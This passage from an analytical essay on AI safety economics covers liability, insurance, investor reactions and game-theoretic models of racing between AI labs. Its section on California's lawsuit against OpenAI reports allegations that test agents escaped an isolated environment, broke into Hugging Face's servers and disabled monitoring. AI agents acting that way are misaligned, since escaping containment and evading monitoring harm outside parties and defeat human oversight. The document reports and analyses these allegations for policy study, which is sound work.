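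The provider also invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because the firms use the model less when they pay for each use.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, nobody invests more in safety, because the provider raises its fees to match and profits stay the same. Adding liability increases safety work if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and safety work may fall. This suggests that it isn't worth arguing for long over who in the chain should pay, at least where the companies can bargain freely and foresee the cost.

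These results are theoretical, and Tsoy did not fit the model to data from real companies. The model excludes catastrophic risks and covers small, frequent errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. It also assumes that AI drives no firm out of the market, and no provider in the model gains by launching before a rival. We can therefore infer little from it about how developers will handle their most dangerous systems, and its encouraging results about competition apply mostly to everyday reliability.

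Even for everyday errors, counting customers' injuries can raise or lower the best level of investment in safety. Safer AI lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more of it, and customers then suffer more of the accidents that no training can prevent. If training can prevent most accidents, counting customers' injuries raises the best level of investment.

### Where the returns run out

Buyers can reward only the safety they can see. Askell and colleagues write that AI is as hard for buyers to inspect as aviation software, and that a neural network's decisions are also difficult to explain. In the numerical example, extra sales worth 7.5 per unit of safety work were enough to close the gap between the developer and society. If only a third of the customers behind those sales can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, the extra sales fall to 2.5 per unit, and the developer stops at x = 1.20,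 leaving expected harm of 30.

The market is even less able to prevent harm to people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which a government might use to suppress political speech. A developer may dislike this use but still find that safeguards cost more than they return if nobody can hold it liable. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing such risks. That request makes sense for a company that is willing to pay for safeguards if its competitors have to pay too.

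Liability can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what the developer owns. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its planned share sale. If one of its models caused $1.31 trillion in damage and a court ordered the company to pay for all of it, its cash would cover a tenth. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, so the developer's real share of the damage could be higher, but it would still be limited.

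A ceiling of this kind weakens some precautions more than others. The company still has a financial reason to make a disaster less likely, because it would lose everything it has, but it has none to limit the damage to $2 trillion instead of $3 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way. It may therefore neglect emergency plans and shutdown systems, which limit damage after an accident, more than it neglects accident prevention.

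Insurance could increase the losses a developer can pay for, but only up to a point. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company told investors a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic has also given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses. Such promises raise the developer's share of moderate losses, but for the largest losses they are worth only what the developer can pay.

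### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 will test how far the law can hold a developer responsible for harm to people who never bought its product. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that the company missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

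The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It relies on two California statutes, one against unfair business practices and one on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger or obstruct a whole community. Nuisance law suits this kind of harm because the victims don't have to be customers. The state argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is an argument about externalities.

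The remedies would change OpenAI's incentives in different ways. Boone reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That would lower T, the payoff for skipping care while others take it. It could work even when the damage is hard to measure, because the court would look at what the developer gained. An order to change the practices would set the level of care directly, rather than leaving it to the developer's own calculations.

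OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. A suit against one company can still influence the others as long as they expect the same treatment after a similar accident, though it will influence them less if they think OpenAI was merely unlucky to get caught.

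The share of the harm a developer expects to bear depends on its chance of getting caught. If a court makes a company pay for half of the harm from each accident, but only half of the accidents come to light, the company expects to bear a quarter. The California Attorney General's Office writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the company lacked the information that any incentive depends on. In the numerical example, a developer that bears all the harm but believes it is half its true size stops at x = 1.61, the same point as one that bears only half.

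Bonta also cites OpenAI's own published findings about agents that disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But he also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so saying nothing or offering reassurance has legal risks too. How developers respond will probably depend on how the court treats OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. The case is too new to have settled these questions, and the state's claims are still allegations.

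Florida's earlier suit against OpenAI is closer to ordinary product liability. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The state filed in June 2026 and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit mainly concerns people who used the product, who already have some protection because harming them can damage a developer's reputation and sales. Hugging Face had no such protection, so California's suit is the better test of whether liability can protect those the market doesn't.

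### Do buyers, insurers and investors penalise unsafe AI?

There is little good evidence on how much an accident costs the developer responsible. Measuring this would require comparing the developer's sales, insurance premiums or share price before and after the accident with those of developers that had none. Most of the available evidence is insiders' accounts, analysts' opinions and single episodes.

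There is better data from other industries. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied recalls by US carmakers in *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006) and found that companies with better reputations suffered more in the market after a recall. If AI is similar, a developer known for safety has more to lose from an accident than a careless rival. But car buyers learn of recalls from an official notice about a specific fault, and AI customers seldom get such clear information.

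#### Insurers

An insurer could encourage safety by charging careless developers more than careful ones. Instead, many insurers seem to be avoiding the risk. In July 2026 they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most policies still did not mention AI in September, and that the market had no clear standard for what they covered. By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

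A blanket insurance exclusion gives a developer little reason to be careful, because it applies to safe and unsafe models alike. It may encourage care indirectly, since a business that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes without insurance has more reason to choose a reliable one, if it can identify one. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, expects insurers' withdrawal to slow the use of AI and proposes four policies to build a working insurance market.

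The developers themselves have limited insurance. People cited in a newspaper report said that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025 (retold in Insurance Journal, 2025). Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. Even $300 million is only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money as self-insurance, and Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for the settlement.

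Part of the reason is that insurers lack reliable data on AI accidents from which to predict losses, according to EconoFact, a publication on economic policy. Without such data, an insurer can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, and customers have the same difficulty. Limited cover is therefore poor evidence that developers are penalized for unsafe AI. It does leave them to pay for more of their own accidents, as far as their money allows.

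#### Investors

Investors have reacted sharply to at least one AI mistake. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. But Microsoft had presented a rival product the day before, so fear of competition may explain some of the fall. The mistake was also embarrassing rather than dangerous, so the episode is stronger evidence that investors care whether a product works than that they care whether it is safe for outsiders.

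In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes calls misbehaving AI a real investment risk that grows as agents gain more access to real systems. He expects the risk to show up as legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches or lost trust among business customers. These are plausible ways for investors to lose money, but he does not estimate how much they have lost so far.

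Anthropic's prospectus is no better as a measure. The company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a company that sells shares has a legal reason to list its risks whether or not investors will pay less because of them. Anthropic's description of its own safety spending may be more revealing. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tries to sound like a normal company. Companies write prospectuses cautiously, but one that expected investors to reward costly safety work would have had good reason to emphasise it.

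## Why competition can make safety work a losing move

In Tsoy's model, no provider gains by launching before a rival. When being first brings a prize, safety work takes time as well as money, and the delay may hurt a developer more than the expense. Customers, courts and insurers still reward some safety work, but that reward has to outweigh the value of a head start.

### Trading safety for speed

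*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this trade with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

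A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, two things change:

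- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en), or complete safety if this exceeds 1.

When μ is high, capability decides the race and cutting corners adds little to a team's chance of winning, so teams are more careful. Enmity between teams makes them less careful. Extra rivals do too, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by making its own AI dangerous.

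How much the teams know about each other also affects safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners to compensate. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins, but it takes full precautions only if it is far enough ahead. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, so the closer the race, the greater the danger. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

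With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams can also lower the risk. With μ at 4, enmity at 0.5 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five reduces it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

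Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where taking risks gains little. They also think teams should sometimes keep what they know about capabilities to themselves, though they admit that secrecy makes agreements harder. This differs from the usual calls for transparency, but it concerns information about capabilities. Letting rivals see how careful a developer is could have a different effect.

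### More firms, same resources

In Armstrong's model, a team gives up safety directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner and the result is more dangerous.

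When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hurt firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, but has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 30. Building it is then worth −2 on average (7 minus 9). A firm that stays out while its rival builds gets −9. If it joins and wins half the time, and joining doesn't raise the danger, it gets −5.5. So it joins, although both firms would get 0 if neither built anything. (With these numbers a firm would also stay out if it were sure that its rival would,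 so the race is not the only equilibrium.)

The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when there are few firms and make it more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support common rules because they relieve it of the pressure to keep up, so a firm that publicly calls for regulation isn't necessarily acting out of concern for the public.

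### The price of a month

These models show the direction of competitive pressure but not its strength. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that strength for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that does less capability research reaches each level of capability later. It spends more months running risky systems, but it knows more about safety when it reaches each level. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two thirds, so the delay is worthwhile.

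Let H be the cumulative hazard, the danger that builds up over the whole period when every lab works at the same pace. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the usual mathematical constant. Let V, the value of a month, be how much H falls if every lab takes a month longer. If only one of N equal labs takes the extra month, H falls by only V/N.

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If there is none, each lab has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. The payoff of a lab that arrives at time T and wins the prize with probability p is

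(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp),

where r is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which waiting makes future money worth less. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how much it matters to be early.

Because the three parts are multiplied together, it is easiest to work out the percentage by which a month's delay raises or lowers each one.

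1. The chance of survival rises by V/N, since the lab removes only the hazard from its own research.
2. Waiting costs r.
3. The chance of the prize falls. If the labs are level, p is 1/N, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(N−1)/N². Let π be the prize's share of everything the labs could win, Π/(Π + NB). The lab then loses a proportion κ(N−1)π/N of its stake.

The lab accepts the delay only if the gain covers both losses:

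V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives Gan's result for a racing lab:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

If the labs decide together, a month's delay removes the full V. They all arrive a month later, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and the condition is just V ≥ r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at a half. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time. A racing lab will accept a delay only if it saves at least 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%, a month, while the labs together would accept any delay that saved 0.25% a month. No lab will therefore accept a month's delay that saves 5%, even though it would benefit the group.

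| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

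A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt. If the labs could delay by no more than a year, their best shared rule would still leave about a 50% chance of catastrophe.

One lab acting alone can reduce the risk only partly. If it adopts the 0.06% share and its two rivals respond in their own interest, they lower their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Under Gan's formula for the contest, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%.

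Better safety research also helps less than one might expect. If labs learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk at an unchanged pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would respond by raising capability work from 50% to 61% of their research, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

Gan's model gives each new lab its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total among the labs. Both find that total danger rises with the number of labs. It is less certain that each lab will devote a larger share of its resources to capability research. If an extra lab adds its own hazard instead of taking a share of the existing hazard, each lab may do less capability research, but total danger still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

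#### Where the numbers come from

Gan rightly calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The calculation therefore shows how much labs would have to care about being early for that pace to make sense, given the assumed danger, but it doesn't predict how fast they will race.

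Under some assumptions, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, 50% is not an equilibrium however much it matters to be early. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, the labs would go past 50% even without a contest. A longer takeoff changes the results less. With a 36-month takeoff, racing still carries the assumed 75% risk, and a common rule cuts it to 4%.

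The common rule is also optimal only from the industry's point of view. Gan leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which would be a reason to go faster, and what everyone outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, which would be a reason to go slower.

### The prize and the ignored hazard

Beyond ordinary impatience, racing labs in Gan's model hurry because they want the prize and because each ignores the part of the risk that falls on the others. It would be useful to know which of these two does more damage, since policies that make a lab pay for harm address only the second.

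Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. A common rule would cut it to 6%, so the contest seems to account for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91% of the gap. But first making each lab bear the whole hazard from its own research, as perfect liability would, lowers the threshold to a third of its former level, 2.75% a month, and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Removing the contest after that cuts the chance by only 27 more points, or 39% of the gap. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

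The order matters because each cause amplifies the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates gives every private reason for hurrying three times as much weight relative to that hazard, and the prize is the largest of those reasons. If either cause disappears, the other does much less harm.

The results also depend on the danger assumed at the start. If racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is counted first and 20% when it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the ignored hazard accounts for slightly more of the gap than the contest does. The racing threshold is then 1.7% a month, about seven times what the labs would require if they acted together.

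### If every lab published everything

In Gan's model, both causes would disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and none would hurry for the prize. Each lab's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so a lab deciding how much research to do would face the same tradeoff as the whole industry. Its condition would become V ≥ r, the same as under a common rule.

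This goes against the common view that open source speeds up a race, but the result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes after three months keeps a three-month head start, which brings back part of the race. Research that it never publishes has the same effect. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too, and counts only the risk of AI escaping control, not the risk of terrorists misusing published work.

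It is also unclear how the labs would all come to publish their capability research. A lab that publishes alone gives its rivals the work that put it ahead and receives nothing in return, so the decision to publish is itself a collective action problem. Publishing safety findings, or disclosing how much computing power goes to safety, would not have the same effect, since a lab could still get ahead on capability.

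### People and language models in a race

In the experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people, rather than the calculating players of theory, behave in a game that Han and three co-authors had introduced in *To regulate or not* (2019). An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned more in that round, but it could make the winner lose everything. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round, so players couldn't plan for the last one.

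In the experiment, a winner's setback did not harm the opponent, so participants faced the competition in Gan's model without its shared hazard. Competition alone was enough for people to choose unsafe development more often than not.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people with a taste for gambling would make more unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. They later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which players chose unsafe development 64% of the time, compared with 56% in the other two. The lower risk may not explain this difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After adjustment for nationality and other traits, the difference between the versions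 was no longer statistically significant from the second round on.

The clearest pattern was the imitation mentioned earlier. Players' odds of choosing unsafe development roughly doubled in the round after their opponent did so. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The two researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

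In August 2026 a larger group that included both researchers gave the same game to seven language models, with 60 records of play for each (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People made unsafe choices 56% of the time, and they varied far more among themselves than the copies of any one model did.

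The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the shares of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with a full breakdown.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

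Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results don't support the idea that more rivals always mean less care, but they are a weak test of it because the payoffs and instructions also changed with the number of players.

These figures are not a reliable measure of how safe the models are, because telling a model that it represented a cautious or a daring executive changed its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also found that a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well be better at this, but a model can give a sensible-looking answer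 without following the game. The human results are more useful for thinking about companies, but they are also limited, because the participants were strangers playing for a few pounds.

### How much being first is worth

If being first is worth little, most of the problem described in this section goes away. In Armstrong's formula, teams that hardly mind losing take full precautions. Of the four payoffs, T falls because a developer that skips precautions gains only a temporary lead.

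*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the prize for reaching advanced AI first is enormous. The first company to do so might take the whole market, because a leading product attracts users, users bring data, and the leader finds it easier to hire. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider races between states as well as companies, and doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the losers.

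Late movers have often won in other technologies, as Google did in search and Facebook did in social networks. In AI, OpenAI released ChatGPT months before Google and Anthropic opened their chatbots to the public, and it still has to compete with both. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by late 2025, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax had begun to beat some leading Western models on particular tests. A lead is also easy to steal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

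Leads in AI have not been permanent so far, which is decent evidence against the first company capturing the market for good. It is weaker evidence about profits. A company that catches up in six months may have spent those months selling at cost while the leader charged a premium. Rivals that match a model on a few tests may also be well behind on the work that customers pay for.

The past may also be a poor guide to a period when AI does most of the research. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress takes only about three of the 18 months. A lab three months behind would be only halfway through when the leader finished, although a three-month gap would have made little difference a year earlier. The main disagreement is about whether that lead would then last, which can't be settled from the record of chatbots.

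Developers act on how much they think winning the race is worth, and many seem to think it is worth a lot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the race for market dominance has led companies to neglect research on future catastrophic risks, and cites reports of rushed tests. Those reports show that companies are hurrying, but not that hurrying benefits them. If it doesn't, better evidence about how quickly companies lose their leads could slow the race even without an agreement to slow down.

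Gan's figures give a rough idea of the effect. If being early counted half as much (κ at half its value), three racing labs would cut capability research from 50% to 8%, the takeoff would last 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. If being early counted for nothing, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%, still twice the 6% under a common rule, because each lab would still ignore the hazard it creates for the others. When the danger at full speed is 25%, the corresponding figures are about 10% and 4%. The objection therefore removes most of the divergence in these scenarios, but only if the prize is small and the labs know it.

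## When shared danger makes restraint pay

In Gan's model, each lab sets its pace once and cannot react when a rival slows down, but real developers watch one another and respond. If a disaster would end everyone's profits, and a developer that holds back can expect its rival to do the same, holding back may earn it more than competing for the prize.

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and its rival can see that capability. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

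Nobody is in danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any time. The hazard is the yearly rate at which disasters strike, and it can grow with the leading firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm caused it. Until then, a firm earns profits at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

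A firm that races raises its own profits by α a year and lowers its rival's by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when both race.

### Three regions

Take two level firms that have just reached the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α−β a year and they face a hazard λ. They can instead pace development, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged in September 2026, by both advancing at speed g. Their profits then grow at only g(α−β), but they stay out of danger. With a constant hazard and a discount rate r, each firm's future profits, measured in years of current profit, are worth

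1/(r − (α−β) + λ) if both race, and

1/(r − g(α−β)) if both pace.

Pacing is at least as good for the pair when

λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

The right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. With g at 0.4 and α−β at 0.10 a year, the threshold is 6% a year. If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. They find three regions:

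- Only racing, if the effective hazard is below (1−g)(α−β).
- Racing and pacing both possible, if it is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α.
- Only pacing, if it is above (1−g)α.

With α at 0.20 and β at 0.10, the cutoffs are 6% and 12%.

To show what changes between the regions, we first consider firms that must choose one speed and keep it. The four payoffs below are in years of current profit, at a discount rate of 20%.

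| Hazard per year | R (both pace) | T (race while the other paces) | S (pace while the other races) | P (both race) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.3 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 7.7 | Deadlock |
| 9% | 6.3 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 5.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | Assurance |

Only the danger differs between the rows, and the game changes at 6% and 12%, the same two cutoffs.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, which matters most at 9%. A firm that stops pacing and starts racing can expect its rival to notice and race too. It then gets 5.3 instead of 7.7, which is less than the 6.3 it would have got by continuing to pace. Pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one as well, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

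### Why racing can continue

A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot make anyone safer by slowing down, because the rival will pass the threshold anyway. A firm that is ahead can keep both safe until the rival catches up. But slowing down alone reduces its annual profit growth by (1−g)α, or 12 percentage points, and at a hazard of 9% the added safety is not worth that loss. If both slow down, each loses only 6 points, because it also avoids the damage from its rival's progress.

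Above 12%, the firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium. "Only pacing" slightly overstates this, because two firms that are exactly level, and each certain the other will race forever, would have no reason to slow down however high the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh exclude that case by requiring each firm's plan to make sense from every position, including those where one firm is ahead.

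Some developers talk as though they were in the middle region. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a joint pause. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a similar explanation, that no lab had paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, as with OpenAI's statement about scaling.

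Even firms that trust each other may wait too long to pause. At a hazard of 9%, two firms that have raced for a year past the threshold would have to pause for about 18 months for safety to catch up. After that year of racing, they value continuing as much as pausing, and if they go any further, they will prefer to keep racing.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If g were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the cutoffs would be 4% and 8%. Gan's racing labs respond to better safety research by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit, but here better research can also end the race. However, this model assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and that nobody has to pay for it. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing often argue that safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and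 to help with the work. If slowing down cut g to 0.2, the cutoffs would rise to 8% and 16%.

### Hidden capabilities

A developer's best model may be months ahead of anything its rivals have seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A firm that stops pacing can now race unseen for L years and build a lead of (1−g)L, which it keeps even if its rival races from then on.

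With the numbers above, pacing survives a lag of up to about six months at a hazard of 6.5%, 13 months at 7%, and four years at 9%. Above 12%, it survives any lag. Secrecy therefore does most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If profits, danger and discounting all ran five times as fast, as they might once AI does most of the research, these limits would shrink, and 13 months would become less than three.

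Developers that want to pace could therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In this version of the model, a system does no harm until its developer deploys it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so an undisclosed system can do harm as well as give its developer a hidden lead.

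More visibility doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can stop only once and for good, and news of its stopping reaches the rival after a random delay. Each firm also thinks that its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing is so dangerous that a disaster is 63% likely within a year. If news takes two years on average, the results depend on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

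- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, the firms may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. At 50%, two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%.

When this trust is about 8%, two willing firms can still agree to stop together if news that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive. If it takes one year, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has really stopped. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, although only within a narrow range of trust.

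### Two countries and one choice

The two-country game of Abraham and colleagues, researchers at the think tank RAND, is much simpler but changes type in a similar way. The countries choose their speed once and at the same time. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, the cost of the added danger. Countries that choose the same speed have equal chances of being first, while a country that holds back alone has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of

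(0.5 − x)(A − B),

whatever the other country does. Once c exceeds this gain, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that accelerating gains a country 24. If the danger reduces each country's payoff by 10, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it reduces each payoff by 40, they are in an assurance game. A country that holds back gives up the 24 for certain, and avoids the loss c from the danger only if the other holds back too. So it should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 24/c likely to do the same, which is 60% when c is 40 and 24% when c is 100. Once the danger is large enough to create an assurance game, increasing it further means that each country needs less trust in the other to hold back.

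This model has no Deadlock region, because one of the countries builds AGI in any case and they gain nothing if both go faster. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn more when both go faster, so they prefer a joint race when the danger is small.

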